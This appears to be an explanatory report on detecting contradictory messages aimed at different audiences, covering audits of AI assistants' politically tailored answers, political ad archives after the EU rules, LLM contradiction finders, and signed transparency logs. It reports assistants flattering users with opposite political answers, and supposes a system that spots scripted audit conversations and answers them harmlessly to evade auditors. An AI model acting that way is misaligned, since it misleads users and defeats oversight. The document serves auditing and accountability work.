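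The two answers were inconsistent on 32.3% of these pages, but only 1.8%, or about six pages, had a direct yes-or-no contradiction. In one pair, the answers differed on whether pregnant women could safely eat feta. Another 18.7% had conflicting numbers, such as "a few weeks or months" and "a few days to a couple of weeks" for how long baby acne takes to clear up. The remaining 11.8% had other mismatches, such as only one answer mentioning that ice cream should be free of raw egg.

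Both answers went to the same person on the same page, so tailoring to different audiences can't explain the conflicts. If mismatches of any kind occur 32.3% of the time without deceit, a mismatch would be poor evidence of deceit. A direct contradiction would be much stronger evidence, with an innocent rate of 1.8%. But all of the direct contradictions came from questions that invited a yes or no, and 11.1% of those questions produced one. An auditor who asks mainly yes-or-no questions should expect an innocent rate higher than 1.8%.

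These rates don't transfer directly to a chatbot, because Hu and colleagues compared two features of a search page and covered only one subject. Google had already hidden some bad answers from users. The researchers found 157 hidden overviews in the pages' code. When a hidden overview had a snippet beside it, the two were consistent only 31% of the time.

An auditor can measure the rate for a particular assistant by asking it the same question repeatedly as the same person. Suppose the assistant answers yes with probability a to a liberal user and b to a conservative one. Two answers to the liberal will disagree with each other with probability 2a(1 − a), and two answers to the conservative with probability 2b(1 − b). An answer to the liberal and an answer to the conservative will disagree with probability

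a(1 − b) + b(1 − a).

Subtracting the average disagreement within each identity leaves exactly

(a − b)²,

which is the extra disagreement due to identity.

Suppose the assistant says yes to the liberal 90% of the time and to the conservative 50% of the time. If each asks once, their answers will differ half the time. But the answers given to two liberals will also differ 18% of the time, and those given to two conservatives 50% of the time, an average of 34%. Identity accounts for only the remaining 16 percentage points. One conflicting pair is therefore weak evidence of tailoring, even though this assistant tailors its answers heavily.

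An auditor can distinguish a real difference from chance by asking the question many times as each user. Suppose the auditor asks 50 times as each and gets 45 yeses as the liberal and 25 as the conservative. If the assistant had a 70% chance of saying yes to either user, a gap that large would appear in fewer than one in 10,000 audits. Each repetition needs a separate conversation, because answers within one conversation tend to resemble each other.

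In Timoneda's audit, GPT-5.5 gave strongly conservative users a mix of liberal, neutral and conservative answers, although they had all sent the same scripted messages. Two of these users could have compared answers, found a contradiction and wrongly concluded that the system had treated them as different audiences.

Törnberg and Schimmel first asked each question once per model and introduction, then repeated the main part of the experiment three more times. Most answers stayed the same across all four runs. Answers varied most for the conservative introduction, but even there the typical variation between runs was about a fifth of the average shift the introduction caused, so chance can't explain that shift.

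The much smaller shift towards Democrats was less certain. It was 0.010 on the researchers' distance scale in the first run, but averaged zero over the four runs, and was 0.012 in a separate run with the models' randomness turned off. The eightfold ratio in the original results therefore comes from dividing by a number that may be close to zero, so the lopsidedness looks real on this measure but its size is very uncertain. The lopsidedness may also depend on the method, since in Timoneda's audit GPT-5.5's average on abortion moved by similar amounts in each direction, up to 1.6 points above and 2.0 points below its answer to an unidentified user.

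### Tailoring that nobody planned

None of these audits shows an intention to deceive. Sycophancy can arise from ordinary training, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce more of the kind those people prefer. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so the model learns to agree. It may then tell liberals and conservatives opposite things even if nobody at the company wanted that.

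In human campaigns, contradictions that match what each audience wants to hear are one of the better signs of deceit. A sycophantic assistant produces the same pattern without any plan to deceive, so an investigator has to look for evidence that sycophancy wouldn't explain.

Asking about harmless subjects such as pizza may help distinguish a general habit of agreeing from an attempt to influence an election. A general habit should affect answers about pizza too, whereas somebody trying to influence an election has no reason to tailor those answers. It would be more suspicious if an assistant agreed with everyone about one candidate's policies but nothing else, or if its shifts consistently helped one side. Grok 4.3's shift towards conservatives but not liberals is lopsided in this way, and Timoneda notes that it fits xAI's stated political aims. But the audit can't show whether xAI intended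 the shift or it was a side effect of other training decisions. Settling that would take evidence from inside the company, such as its instructions to the people who rated the answers.

Sycophancy also isn't inevitable. Hu and colleagues asked each of 118 questions in positive, neutral and negative forms, such as whether something was "safe" or "unsafe" during pregnancy. They found no significant link between the question's slant and that of Google's AI Overview.

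Simulated users may get different treatment from real ones. Timoneda's simulated users all followed the same script, while real conservatives differ in how they write and what else they bring up. Timoneda also reached OpenAI's, Anthropic's and xAI's models through their APIs. The consumer apps may add instructions or memories of earlier conversations that change the answers. Kearney and colleagues used real people's conversations, but those people never asked the final questions.

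A system that meant to deceive and kept a complete record of its conversations could also easily spot fifty users who open with the same seven messages. It could give all of them the same harmless answer while continuing to tailor what it told everyone else. The systems in these audits probably didn't do this, but an auditor who suspected this kind of evasion would have to vary the wording and spread the questions over many accounts and several weeks. The answers would then vary more by chance, so the auditor would need more conversations to detect the same difference.

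## Advertising archives, donated data and automated comparison

A reporter can ask an AI assistant the same question as often as she likes, but she can't ask a campaign to show her the advertisement it sent to pensioners in another town. To compare what the campaign told different groups, she needs copies of messages it never meant her to see. She can search the archives of the platforms that sold the advertising space, or ask volunteers to save the advertisements they see.

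### What the platforms' archives show

Facebook opened its Ad Library in May 2018. According to *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024), the library shows the content of each political advertisement, the account that ran it, who paid, how much they spent and how many people saw it, with a breakdown of those people by place and demographic group. Political advertisements stay in the library after they stop running. Other advertisements appear only while they run, without figures on spending or audience.

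A reader can therefore compare one sender's political advertisements, but it is harder to find out whom each one was meant to reach. *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* gives the example of an advertiser with two advertisements, one for people interested in NPR, the American public radio network, and one for people interested in the reality show *Duck Dynasty*. The library might list both interests without revealing which advertisement went to which group. If the river company advertised this way, a reader would find one promise of 400 jobs and one of 20, and learn that the company had aimed one at each town. She could guess which town got which promise, but she would then be assuming the match between message and audience that makes a contradiction suspicious.

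In May 2022, Facebook's owner, Meta, began publishing targeting information for political advertisements that had run since August 2020, according to *Fifty Shades of Greenwashing* (2025). But when Votta, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, monitored 11,127 political advertisers around Germany's 2025 election, the public ad library provided targeting data only for the previous 7, 30 or 90 days.

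Google also kept a political ad archive, but Liberties (2024), a European civil rights group, complained that it covered only "election ads", a narrower category than political advertising under EU law. Snapchat published targeting data down to the postal code, as the Future Coalition PAC case showed.

The archives contain little information about moderation. *How Algorithms Shape the Distribution of Political Advertising* (2022) found that Facebook had removed at least one advertisement from 31% of the advertisers studied, and Google from 18%. Neither company's archive recorded why or when. Moderators also treated copies of the same advertisement differently, so a search may find one copy and miss the rest.

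Many political advertisements never enter the political part of the library, mainly because Facebook relies on advertisers to declare them. *Facebook Ads Monitor* (2020) examined advertisements collected independently during Brazil's 2018 elections and found many political ones that the library lacked. A few carried the disclaimer that Brazilian election law requires, although their advertisers had not declared them to Facebook. The company also uses software and human reviewers to look for undeclared political advertisements, but it seems to miss most of them. *Political Advertising on Facebook During the 2022 Australian Federal Election* (2025) cites an estimate that Meta's systems fail to detect 92.3% of undeclared political advertisements in the EU.

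At a detection rate of 7.7%, Meta would catch both halves of a contradictory pair of undeclared advertisements about 0.6% of the time (0.077 × 0.077) if it caught each one independently. The real figure is probably higher, since the signs that reveal one of an advertiser's messages may also reveal the other. Still, the library works far better for finding contradictions by advertisers who follow the rules, as Future Coalition PAC did when it put its name on its advertisements.

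Stricter checking would also stop some harmless advertisers. *Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems* (2021) describes a test during the 2018 American elections in which researchers submitted advertisements about things like national parks and Veterans Day events. Facebook wrongly blocked 4.2% of them as political. The researchers found no sign that Google was enforcing its policy on these advertisements, and couldn't tell whether Google was more accurate or wasn't checking them.

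### Copies from volunteers' browsers

In data donation, volunteers give researchers a record of what a platform showed them, often through a browser extension. Who Targets Me, a British organisation that collects advertisements this way, started in 2017, before Facebook had an ad library. In 2025, researchers were still publishing work based on its data on the 2017 British election.

ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, built a browser extension called the Political Ad Collector. ProPublica's *Facebook Allowed Questionable Ads in German Election Despite Warnings* describes how the extension preserved advertisements from the 2017 German election. A Facebook page called Greenwatch, which had more than 10,000 likes, ran cartoons mocking the Green party over electric cars, gender-neutral bathrooms and other subjects. Nine days before the vote, the Greens complained to Facebook that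 the page's named contact didn't exist. Facebook neither removed the advertisements nor traced them. Greenwatch deleted its page and website after the election, leaving only the nine advertisements that volunteers' browsers had captured.

Those copies preserve what Greenwatch said, but not who was behind it. The media regulator for North Rhine-Westphalia tried to find out and failed, because it had no clear legal power to demand the information from Facebook.

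Donated collections also reflect who donates. Working with Spiegel Online, Süddeutsche Zeitung and Tagesschau, ProPublica gathered about 800 political advertisements in Germany, a tiny fraction of the total. Hardly any came from the far-right AfD, most likely because the party wasn't targeting people who would install the tool that collected the advertisements.

The balance of a volunteer panel matters more for finding contradictions than for finding single advertisements, because the investigator needs volunteers in both audiences. Suppose a panel has 5,000 volunteers on the left and 50 on the far right, and a sender shows each group its own message, reaching one person in 1,000. The chance that at least one volunteer sees the message is more than 99% on the left but only about 5% on the far right, so the chance of collecting both messages is about 5%. Adding 100 volunteers on the far right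 would raise that chance to about 14%, while adding 5,000 on the left would barely change it.

Platforms can also obstruct data collection. New York University's Ad Observatory gathered advertisements through a browser extension called Ad Observer. In October 2020, Facebook demanded that the researchers stop, and in August 2021 it disabled their accounts, which also cut off their access to Ad Library data. Facebook said that the extension collected information about people who had not consented, and cited its obligations under a privacy order from the US Federal Trade Commission. The researchers replied that these people were advertisers, whose names were already public in the advertisements. A senior official at the commission then wrote to Facebook that the order didn't prevent the company from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

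### EU law and the withdrawal of Meta and Google

Article 39 of the EU's Digital Services Act now requires very large platforms, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, to keep a public, searchable archive of all their advertisements, political or not. Each advertisement must stay in the archive until a year after it last ran, with its content, the advertiser, the payer, the main targeting criteria and the number of people reached. If a platform removes an advertisement as illegal or against its own rules, it must give the reason in the archive but leave out the content and the names of the advertiser and payer, so an investigator who wants the text has to save it before the removal.

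Regulation 2024/900, which has applied in full since 10 October 2025, adds rules for political advertising. The European Commission says that a political advertisement, online or on paper, must carry a label showing who paid for it, what it cost and which audience, if any, it targeted. The law firm Osborne Clarke adds that publishers must keep a fuller notice about each advertisement, including the source of the money and the period of publication, for seven years after the advertisement last appeared.

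The regulation also provides for a single European repository of online political advertisements. The repository could fix two of the problems above, since a reader could follow a sender across platforms and see the intended audience of each message. The European Commission's technical rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/818* (2026), date from 9 April 2026, but in September the Commission was still working to set up the repository.

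By then, two of the largest sellers of online advertising had stopped taking political advertisements in the EU. Google announced its withdrawal in November 2024, in Kroeber-Riel's *An update on political advertising in the European Union* (2024), and stopped in September 2025. Meta followed on 6 October. In *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), Meta blamed "unworkable requirements and legal uncertainties", especially the limits on targeting. Google objected that the definition of political advertising was too broad to apply reliably, and said it lacked good data on local elections in 27 countries.

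The withdrawal also damaged the record of earlier campaigns. Google had promised in its *Update to Political Content policy (September 2025)* (2025) that past election advertisements would "remain publicly accessible", subject to its retention policies. On 28 September, the Irish newsletter writer Liz Carolan noticed that they were gone. 404 Media's *Google Just Removed Seven Years of Political Advertising History from 27 Countries* reports that the lost archive had shown whom advertisers targeted, how much they spent on each advertisement, and which candidate or party it was for. The Irish Times (2025) notes that the platforms' archives had let people analyse two general elections, several referendums and two presidential campaigns in Ireland.

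Meta kept its old political archive, but Indicator, a publication about digital investigations, reports that the company removed details of audience targeting and daily spending in the EU, leaving only one total for each advertiser since 2019. Meta also deletes political advertisements after seven years. Who Targets Me calculated in *The disappearing ad library* that the first European ones would be deleted in April 2026. On that schedule, Meta has already deleted the advertisements from the European elections of May 2019 and will delete the FDP's from 2021 in 2028.

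Researchers can still use the advertisements they copied in time. *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media* (2026) uses more than 110,000 advertisements from Meta's library, run by 968 candidates and 453 parties in 25 countries during the 2024 European elections. Nobody will be able to assemble a similar collection for the next European elections unless Meta reverses its decision or advertisers move to platforms with equally good archives.

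### Hungary after the ban

The Hungarian parliamentary election of April 2026 was an early test of what the archives record when platforms ban political advertising. Political Capital (2026), a research institute in Budapest, found that most political advertisements disappeared, but that others passed the filters and reached large audiences. Lakmusz's *Despite Meta's ban, Fidesz candidates successfully posted 162 political ads on Facebook* (2026) reports that 14 of the 106 constituency candidates of Fidesz, then the ruling party, ran the 162 advertisements in January, and that Meta caught only a fraction of them. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) reports 457 advertisements from Fidesz and two opposition parties in the first six weeks of the year. EDMO's *The Houdini ads* describes how many of the advertisements that passed the filters appeared under unrelated categories such as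 Business, Finance or Autos.

Meta did better with NEM, a group close to the government that it had reason to watch. Arning's *To Ban or not to Ban?* found that NEM launched 183 advertisements after the ban, at a cost of at least €200,000. Meta classified 84% of them as political, though often only after many people had seen them. *The Enforcement Gap* (Voltsichina, Molnár and colleagues, 2026) found that when Political Capital reported advertisements directly, Meta removed 61% and Google removed none of 15, even though Meta had already taken down nearly identical ones.

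None of these rates measures how many political advertisements went undetected. The 61% covers advertisements that somebody had already found and reported, and NEM was well known. Even a rough count is impossible for Google, because its archive lists no breaches of the ban. Arning couldn't establish whether any political advertisements had run on YouTube.

Voltsichina and colleagues also examined four Facebook pages that aimed AI-generated videos at the same constituency near Budapest, which has about 76,000 registered voters.

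| Page | Advertisements | What it promoted | Accounts reached by its most successful advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nem a mi háborúnk (Not Our War) | 379 | Fear of war, in line with the government's campaign | 25,920 |
| Nem a mi utunk (Not Our Way) | 112 | The same theme, partly with the same videos | 97,904 |
| Kutyakalandok (Dog Adventures) | 121 | The small Two-Tailed Dog Party, against the main opposition party, Tisza | 158,687 |
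| Tiszta Jövőt! (For a Clean Future!) | 50 | The small Democratic Coalition, against Tisza | 115,283 |

Both small parties disowned the pages that claimed to support them. A single organisation might have run all four pages, frightening some voters with the government's message and urging others to vote for a different opposition party, or several organisations might have had the same idea. The library records what each page published and how many accounts it reached, but not who operated it, and Voltsichina and colleagues do not claim that the four had a common origin.

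One video connects the two pages about war. It uses a young couple's "Mr." and "Mrs." mugs to tell their story, which ends when the husband dies as a soldier. Meta finished removing ten advertisements for it from Nem a mi háborúnk on 28 February. On the same day, the video appeared on Nem a mi utunk, a page created the day before. The new advertisement ran until 24 March and reached 76,831 accounts. Meta evidently did not link the two pages, although their videos and targeting were identical.

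The library also doesn't record when Meta classified an advertisement as political. The researchers sometimes saw the label appear only after the advertisement had stopped running, so a reporter who searched for political advertisements during the campaign would not have found these in time to warn anyone.

The ban may still have done more good than harm. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) reports that journalists at Lakmusz, a Hungarian fact-checking outlet, considered its overall effect positive. With fewer advertisements, a campaign has fewer chances to tell separate groups different things. But before the ban, a party that followed the rules left a public record of who paid for its advertisements and how much was spent. A party that advertises on Meta's platforms in the EU today has to hide that its message is political, and the archives have always handled undeclared advertisements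 worst. The new law was also not much of a threat in Hungary at first, since Liberties found that the country had not named an authority to enforce it as of January 2026.

### Searching for contradictions by machine

Somebody still has to compare the messages in an archive. EDJNet's *How parties court voters online* (2019) describes how journalists at Der Spiegel tried this with Facebook's ad library before the 2019 European elections. Germany's Social Democrats showed more than two-thirds of their advertisements only to men or only to women, but the journalists found no sign of promises meant for just one sex. This was a first look at thousands of advertisements, and Facebook refused to publish the exact targeting, so the journalists could easily have missed different promises to groups that a party had chosen by their interests.

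Language models could do much of this reading. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) describes CLAIRE, a tool that helps Wikipedia editors find contradictions between articles. CLAIRE takes a short factual statement, searches Wikipedia for relevant passages and judges whether any of them conflict with it, using what it has found to choose its next search. It can also check whether two similar names belong to different people, and look up unfamiliar terms. It then scores the statement from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be inconsistent, and shows the evidence to a person, who decides whether there is a contradiction.

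In one of the researchers' examples, Wikipedia said that François de Bourbon-Montpensier received the dukedom of Châtellerault in 1515, while a table on another page dated the title to 1492, the year he was born. An editor who read only one of the pages would have had no reason to doubt it.

Eight experienced editors each spent 30 minutes looking for contradictions in one article with the CLAIRE tool, and 30 minutes on another article with any other help they liked, including search engines and chatbots. They found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with CLAIRE, and seven of the eight said it made them more confident. The group was small, and the researchers had chosen articles they knew contained several contradictions, so the gain might differ on ordinary pages.

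CLAIRE is much less reliable without a person. On a test set of 478 facts, it classified 69.3% correctly, while a program that called every fact consistent would have scored 59%. A simpler system that searched once and then gave a verdict scored 69%. The researchers made the test hard by filtering out most facts that showed no hint of a conflict. CLAIRE ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and would probably do better with a current model.

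From a random sample of 700 Wikipedia facts, CLAIRE flagged 44 as possibly inconsistent, and the researchers confirmed 23. Nearly half of its warnings were false, but even an unreliable tool can save a lot of work, because checking 44 facts against the whole encyclopedia is much easier than checking 700.

The 23 confirmed cases imply that at least 3.3% of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict another fact there. These contradictions mostly come from outdated information and ordinary mistakes, so the figure is a rough estimate of how often a very large text with many authors contradicts itself innocently. Over half of the contradictions in the researchers' wider collection involved numbers, and many of those differed by only one. A party with thousands of advertisements will probably have some innocent contradictions too.

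Unlike Wikipedia articles, political advertisements each have a sender, so the tool could compare only messages from the same sender. The 110,000 advertisements from the European elections make about 6 billion pairs. If the 1,421 candidates and parties had each run the same number, only about 4 million of those pairs would come from the same sender. Instead of comparing pairs, the tool could look in every advertisement for the answer to one question, such as whether the party would allow a new airport, and sort the answers by sender. That would take 110,000 readings per question, but it would miss any contradiction on a question nobody had thought to ask.

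If the archive also recorded the intended audience, the tool could check whether the conflicting messages matched what each group wanted to hear. If an honest party's mistakes are as likely to displease an audience as to please it, the chance that ten independent mistakes would all please their audiences is one in 1,024. This test could be much more informative than counting contradictions, but it depends on the targeting data that Facebook withheld in 2019 and that Meta cut back in 2025.

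CLAIRE sometimes treated two people's differing beliefs as a contradiction, or compared facts from different periods. It would make these errors more often with advertisements, because campaigns change their policies and often quote opponents to disagree with them. Campaigns also make many claims through pictures, video or tone. A tool that looked only for factual conflicts might have missed the contradiction in Future Coalition PAC's advertisements, which was mainly in how they judged Harris.

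Searching one sender at a time would also miss a sender that uses several names. Comparing every page with every other wouldn't help much, because rival parties contradict each other all the time. An investigator may do better to look first for identical material, such as the video of the mugs, and use it to link pages that claim to be separate. They could then search the linked pages for conflicting messages.

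### Messages outside the archives

The planned European repository will cover only online advertisements. A political leaflet in the EU must show who paid for it, which helps with attribution, but a reader who wants to compare leaflets from two towns will still need someone to send her the one from the other town. According to Liberties, the repository rules also don't apply when a campaign pays an influencer to work its message into an ordinary post.

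Private messages and phone calls leave outsiders even less evidence. If a messaging service uses end-to-end encryption, even the company that runs it can't read what a campaign sent, and most people don't record their calls. Investigators therefore depend on recipients to keep copies and hand them over. Recipients will probably hand over the messages that annoyed them, but a well-tailored message pleases the person who gets it, so investigators may receive neither of two contradictory messages.

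The company that runs an AI assistant can keep a copy of every conversation, but the public can see only samples. WildChat, which researchers released in 2024, contains about a million conversations with ChatGPT from people who agreed to share them in return for free access. It is closer to ProPublica's collector than to an ad library, because it includes only volunteers. It also contains little information about them, so anyone comparing ChatGPT's answers to conservatives and liberals would have to guess each user's politics from what they had typed.

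The EU's rules on advertising archives don't require developers to publish their assistants' ordinary answers. Publishing them would also raise a privacy problem that Facebook didn't have with its library, because an advertisement contains only the sender's words, while a conversation with a chatbot may include the user's symptoms, debts or family quarrels. If the developer removed the user's side, many of the answers would make no sense, and nobody could tell which group the user belonged to.

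Auditors could avoid this problem by running paired audits with invented users on every new release of an assistant and publishing the full conversations with the date and version. This would preserve the answers of releases that later become unavailable, as Grok 3 has, but it would not reveal what the assistant had told real people.

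## Signed public logs that reveal when people are shown different records

Anyone who uses an archive has to trust whoever keeps it. A platform could delete an old advertisement, change its date, or show a regulator a different version of the archive from the one the public sees, and an ordinary reader would struggle to prove it. Security engineers have a partial solution, the signed public log, which lets two people compare one short string of characters to find out whether a server has shown them different records.

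Signed public logs are best known for their use with websites. When a browser connects to a bank, the site presents a certificate in which a certification authority vouches that a cryptographic key belongs to the bank. Dahlberg, Pulls and colleagues (2018), in *Aggregation-Based Certificate Transparency Gossip*, explain that any of hundreds of trusted authorities can normally issue a certificate for any site. An attacker who compromises one of them could therefore impersonate the bank. Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs in which the bank can look for certificates it didn't request.

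### A log with four entries

Suppose the river company keeps a public log of its official statements. The first four entries give the number of jobs, the opening date, the route of the bypass and the limit on noise. The log relies on a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string, typically 32 bytes. Changing one letter produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same hash.

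The company's server hashes the four statements to get h1, h2, h3 and h4. It then joins neighbouring hashes and hashes each pair:

h12 = H(h1, h2) and h34 = H(h3, h4).

Doing the same again gives a single hash, the root:

h1234 = H(h12, h34).

This structure is a Merkle tree, and its root depends on every letter of all four statements. The company signs the root, together with the number of entries and the time. Anyone can check the signature, but only someone with the company's private key could have made it.

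A resident can check that the noise limit is in the log without downloading the rest. The server sends her h3 and h12. She hashes the noise statement to get h4, combines it with h3 to get h34, combines that with h12, and checks that the result matches the signed root. For a log with 67 million entries, the server would need to send only 26 hashes.

She can also use a consistency proof to check that the company hasn't rewritten anything since her last visit. *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs* (Chuat, Szalachowski and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a log that grows from four entries to six. The new root is H(h1234, h56), so the server sends h56 as the proof, and the resident combines it with the old root she saved, h1234. If the result matches the new signed root, the first four entries are unchanged.

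### A different log for each town

The company can pass all of these checks and still deceive both towns by keeping two logs. The first entry promises 400 jobs in the log it shows the east town and 20 in the log it shows the west town. Each log has its own root, so the company can give every resident valid proofs for the log she sees. Engineers call this a split view. Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues (2020) point out in *Think Global, Act Local* that a server can always do this if its clients communicate only with the server. Each town sees a consistent record, so nobody has a reason for suspicion until the two towns compare what they were shown.

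But residents can now compare what they were shown very easily. If a resident of each town holds a signed root for four entries, and the two roots differ, the company has signed two incompatible accounts of the same record. Nobody has to interpret a leaflet's wording or argue about whether two promises could both be true. The company also can't blame a residents' association, because both signatures were made with the company's own key.

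The company also can't secretly repair the split later, because every new root depends on all the earlier entries. The two logs will have different roots for as long as they exist. Chuat and colleagues use this property to save storage. Once a client has checked that a larger tree extends a smaller one, it can discard the smaller tree's root without reducing its chance of detecting an attack.

The evidence is weaker if the two roots are for logs of different sizes. A root for four entries and a root for six should differ, so the residents have to ask the company for a consistency proof. The company can't produce a valid one, but it can send nonsense or pretend its server is down. In the version of Certificate Transparency that Chuat and colleagues studied, these proofs are unsigned, so the residents would have no document to show anyone else. Chuat and colleagues recommend that other people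 request the same proof from the log and see whether they also fail to get a valid one.

### Conflicting roots without deceit

Two conflicting signed roots prove only that the operator broke the log's rules, which operators have done by accident. Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* lists 23 failures of certificate logs between 2016 and 2025, four of which involved inconsistent signed roots. Most of the identified causes are technical, such as badly chosen storage systems. One is a security compromise, and none is an operator's attempt to deceive anyone, although four causes are unknown.

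In February 2017, an outage at Amazon's storage service led a log run by the company Venafi to publish inconsistent roots. In Certificate Transparency Policy's *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs* (2017), a public mailing-list discussion, the operator said that an automatic restoration of data had triggered the error. In 2021, a single bit changed in a stored hash in DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log. Repairing the log would have required finding a text that matched the damaged hash, which is not feasible. Chrome (2021) retired the log but stressed that there was no evidence that DigiCert was at fault, since a hardware failure or even a cosmic ray can cause such an error.

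Signed roots show whether two versions of a log conflict and who signed them, but an investigator still has to consider how often such conflicts happen innocently. The differences between the versions can help distinguish deception from accident. If one version contains a false certificate for a bank and the version shown to the bank omits it, an accident is unlikely. An error in restoring a database is more likely to produce differences that benefit nobody.

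Browser makers can retire a log without deciding whether its operator was dishonest, because a broken log is useless either way. The two towns, however, would probably care a great deal whether the cause was dishonesty or error.

### Passing roots between clients

Someone still has to compare the two roots. One method is gossip, in which clients pass on the roots they have seen. Chuat and colleagues designed a version that uses ordinary web traffic. A browser sends its latest root to each participating website it visits, and the website replies with a root it has received from other visitors. If an attacker shows a false log to everyone in one country, one person who takes a laptop abroad and visits a participating website may expose it.

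A simulation covered a year of traffic in 112 countries, with 0.1% of clients, or about 2.5 million, taking part. The log published a new root every two hours. In the first version of the protocol, browsers and websites exchanged only roots, and had to request a consistency proof from the log whenever two roots represented different log sizes. This added 8.6 requests to the log for every 100 secure connections. When browsers and websites also exchanged the proofs, this fell to about six requests per 100,000 connections. At the end of a two-hour period, about 70% of the participating clients held a root from the last 24 hours.

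Comparing records this way takes little effort, but it works only if the victim reaches an honest website that takes part. Dahlberg and colleagues suggested a method in which routers and other network equipment copy the roots that pass through them and check those roots with the log. This requires no changes to browsers or websites, but the roots must travel unencrypted, and the method can't protect someone whose whole connection the attacker controls.

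Browser makers did not adopt gossip. The blog post *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* (Educated Guesswork, 2023) explains that browsers have no obvious way to find and contact one another. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, worked on a gossip document but abandoned it, and the post's author knew of no browser that had implemented gossip.

### Asking witnesses to sign

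The other method uses witnesses, which are independent servers that store the roots they have accepted from each log. In Meiklejohn and colleagues' protocol, a log sends each new root to the witnesses. Each witness replies with the latest root it has accepted and requests a consistency proof between that root and the new one. It accepts the new root only if the proof is valid. A client then requests signed copies from the witnesses and accepts a root once enough witnesses agree on it.

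Suppose there are seven witnesses, of which at most two are dishonest, and a client requires five signatures. If the company wanted both towns to accept different roots for four entries, it would need five signatures on each, or ten in total. With only seven witnesses, at least three would have to sign both roots. At least one of those three is honest, and an honest witness would not sign two roots that conflict. In general, with N witnesses, F of them dishonest and Q signatures required, the method works if

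2Q − N > F.

Gossip detects a split view after a client has accepted it, whereas this protocol prevents clients from accepting one. But it requires enough witnesses to be online. If the two dishonest witnesses in the example refuse to answer, all five honest ones must be available, or clients can't accept any new roots. Adding witnesses makes this requirement easier to meet. With 17 witnesses and still two dishonest ones, ten signatures are enough, and by Meiklejohn and colleagues' formula each honest witness needs to be online only about 71% of the time.

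The protocol needs little storage and runs quickly. A stored root takes up 112 bytes, so a witness can keep millions of them in a few hundred megabytes. Meiklejohn and colleagues simulated the protocol on one computer, delaying each message by a tenth of a second to imitate a worldwide network. With settings meant to resemble web certificates, enough witnesses accepted a new root within about half a second, and a client could collect their signatures in another fifth of a second. In the harshest test, where a quarter of the witnesses were dishonest and the others were online 90% of the time, acceptance took about three seconds.

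Everyone must also rely on the same set of witnesses, which is harder to achieve. If the east town trusted one set and the west town another, the company could show each set a different log, and every witness could do its job honestly without noticing. Meiklejohn and colleagues leave open how to change the set safely over time. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a draft internet standard, deals with differing sets by having monitors compare the roots signed by every witness that any browser trusts.

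Witnesses may also be able to show that two records differ, but not how they differ. A basic witness receives roots and proofs, while the entries stay with the log's operator, who can withhold them and blame an outage. Benjamin and colleagues therefore also describe mirrors, which copy the entries before signing. Mirrors cost more to run, but if the company showed different logs to two mirrors, anyone could read both job figures.

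### What is in use in 2026

Neither method seems to protect ordinary web browsing yet. When an authority issues a certificate, a log normally returns a signed promise to add it to the tree, usually within 24 hours. The browser checks only this promise. This lets a new site go online immediately, but a dishonest log could make the promise and never add the certificate. As of 2023, Chrome required promises from two or three logs, depending on how long the certificate was valid.

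Google does much of the comparing for Chrome. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes a central monitor that checks whether each log's tree is consistent and contains the certificates it should. Chrome also checks a small sample of users' connections to see whether Google knows about the logs' promises. Google's *Opt-in SCT Auditing* says this gives users something like herd immunity, but acknowledges that attackers could still misuse a certificate without being detected. Educated Guesswork notes that an attacker might use the false certificate only rarely, or cut the victim off from Google afterwards. The arrangement also relies on Google to report what it finds.

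A replacement called Merkle Tree Certificates is being tested. An authority must first put a certificate in its own log, and the browser accepts the certificate only if enough outside parties have signed the log. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) reports that Chrome and Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, were already testing this on real traffic in February 2026, with an ordinary certificate backing up every test connection. Google's main reason for the change is that quantum-resistant signatures are large, and the new design needs fewer of them. In May 2026, *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store* (Clements, 2026) announced that organisations could apply from July to provide signatures for testing. Google plans to invite organisations that already run certificate logs to help launch the first public ones in early 2027, and to admit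 more authorities later that year.

Witnesses have made more progress with software. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes a network that has covered logs for the Go programming language, Android and computer firmware, among others. It reports that trusted custodians hold 15 purpose-built witness devices. But a single team, Google's TrustFabric, is responsible for all of those devices, and the network needs more independent operators, according to the post. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* describes one such operator, which runs witnesses for testing and for staging, the last stage before full service.

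Messaging apps need logs for a similar reason. When Ana sends Ben an encrypted message, the app's server tells her phone which key belongs to him. A dishonest server could substitute its own key and read the message. If the server must log everyone's keys, Ben's phone can check that his is listed correctly, but the server could still present a split view, showing Ben the right key and Ana the false one. WhatsApp and Apple announced such logs in 2023. Slides from an IETF (2024) meeting on a common standard still presented witnesses as an addition to the planned design.

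### What an AI company could log

An AI company could log any text or file that is supposed to be the same for many people, including its published policies, official statements and each version of its software. It could also log system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation begins. To keep a prompt secret, the company could log only its hash. A court that later obtained the prompt could then check whether its hash matched the one in the log.

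Apple has applied the idea to Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. When Apple announced the system in 2024, it said it would list the servers' software in a public log and that its devices would send data only to servers that could prove they were running listed software.

In *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability*, Hof and Carle (2017) built a log for Debian, a widely used version of Linux, and tested it on more than 3,000 real updates. They wanted to stop an attacker from sending one victim a correctly signed update with a hidden flaw while everyone else got a clean one. To deal with the possibility that a log might show different records to different people, they entered its root in another log run by a different operator, which requires less cooperation than a network of witnesses.

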